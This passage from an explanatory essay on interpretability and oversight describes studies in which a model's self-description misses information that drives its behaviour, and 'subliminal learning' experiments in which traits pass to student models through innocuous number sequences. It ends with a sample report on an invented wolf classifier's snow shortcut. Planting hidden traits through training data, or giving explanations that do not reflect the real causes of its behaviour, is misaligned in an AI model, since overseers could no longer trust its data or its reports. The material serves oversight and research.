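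Other behaviour doesn't depend on the reportable part. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that part. The model then named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A model's own description can therefore miss information that guides its behaviour. Variance is a poor measure of importance, and the method covers only concepts that fit a single vocabulary entry, so the study doesn't show that 90% of the processing is beyond words.

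This would apply to an image classifier only if the classifier had something like a vocabulary. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) used the 1,000 class names of 19 ImageNet transformers as that vocabulary. They used fewer than 600 names to fit a rotation between the classifiers' class directions and a language model's word directions. When they rotated the language model's directions for names left out of the fit into a classifier, those directions raised the score of the right class above almost all others.

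"Snow" and "watermark" are not ImageNet classes, so an investigator testing a shortcut this way would have to use edited images to show that the rotated direction for "snow" tracks snow and not paleness. The finding applies more directly to vision-language models that explain their own answers. If replacing "snow" with "grass" inside such a model changed its explanation but not its answer "wolf", the overseer would have reason to distrust the explanation.

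The other finding is that a model can pick up a trait from training data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the obsession. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a similar result from Cloud and colleagues in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They gave the classifier three extra outputs that stood for no digit. A student network that learned only to copy those three outputs recognised over 50% of digits, compared with 10% by guessing.

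Vision-language models can pass on preferences too. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, trained a teacher to prefer one animal and had it write numbers in response to pictures of geometric shapes. In their clearest case, a student trained on the numbers chose the panda 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for a student of a neutral teacher. The gap shrank to 1.6 points when the teacher sampled its numbers at random instead of choosing the most likely ones. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used number sequences without pictures, and 53 of 56 students represented unrelated images as slightly closer to the teacher's trait.

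These experiments transferred preferences, concepts and skills. The finding would matter here only if a classifier learned from another model's outputs and acquired that model's reliance on a cue. It is also unclear how similar the two models must be. Amjith and colleagues state that the models must share a base model, while *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that transfer requires neither the same starting weights nor the same architecture.

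An investigator could train one student model on the outputs of a wolf classifier that uses snow and another on the outputs of one that doesn't, using only pictures without snow for both. If adding or removing snow in test pictures then affected the first student more, an overseer could no longer rule out the shortcut by checking that a model's training pictures contain no snow.

### What a careful report contains

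A report to an overseer should name the cue, describe the operation that defines it, and state how much larger its effect is than that of control edits. It should also say which rival explanations the tests ruled out and what remains unexplained. The report should identify the classifier version and the source of the test images, because the classifier's reliance on the cue can change after retraining.

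Here is such a report for the invented wolf classifier that responds to pale ground. It assumes that all 90 photographs whose prediction changed were among the 160 successful edits.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Pale ground (provisional) |
| Operation | Replace the snow with brown grass, using a stated editor and settings; checkers confirmed 160 of 200 edits |
| Effect beyond control | The probability of "Wolf" falls by 0.35 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.39) more than when different snow replaces the snow |
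| Rivals excluded | "Snow", because white sand lowers the probability by only 0.01 more than the control |
| Rivals not excluded | The overall brightness of the picture |
| Unexplained remainder | 70 of the 160 photographs keep the label "Wolf" on brown grass; cause unknown |

The overseer can treat this as a warning and keep the classifier away from snow, beaches and pale concrete until it passes further tests. A developer who wants to remove the cue should wait for the brightness result, since darkening the ground may not be enough.

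All the photographs show wolves, so the classifier may have kept the label on the remainder because it recognised the animal. The investigator should repeat the edit on photographs of huskies on snow that the classifier labels "Wolf". If any keep that label on brown grass, this suggests that the classifier is using another cue or has general difficulty telling the two animals apart. If she hasn't run that test, the entry should say "not measured", because an overseer could easily take a blank to mean "none".
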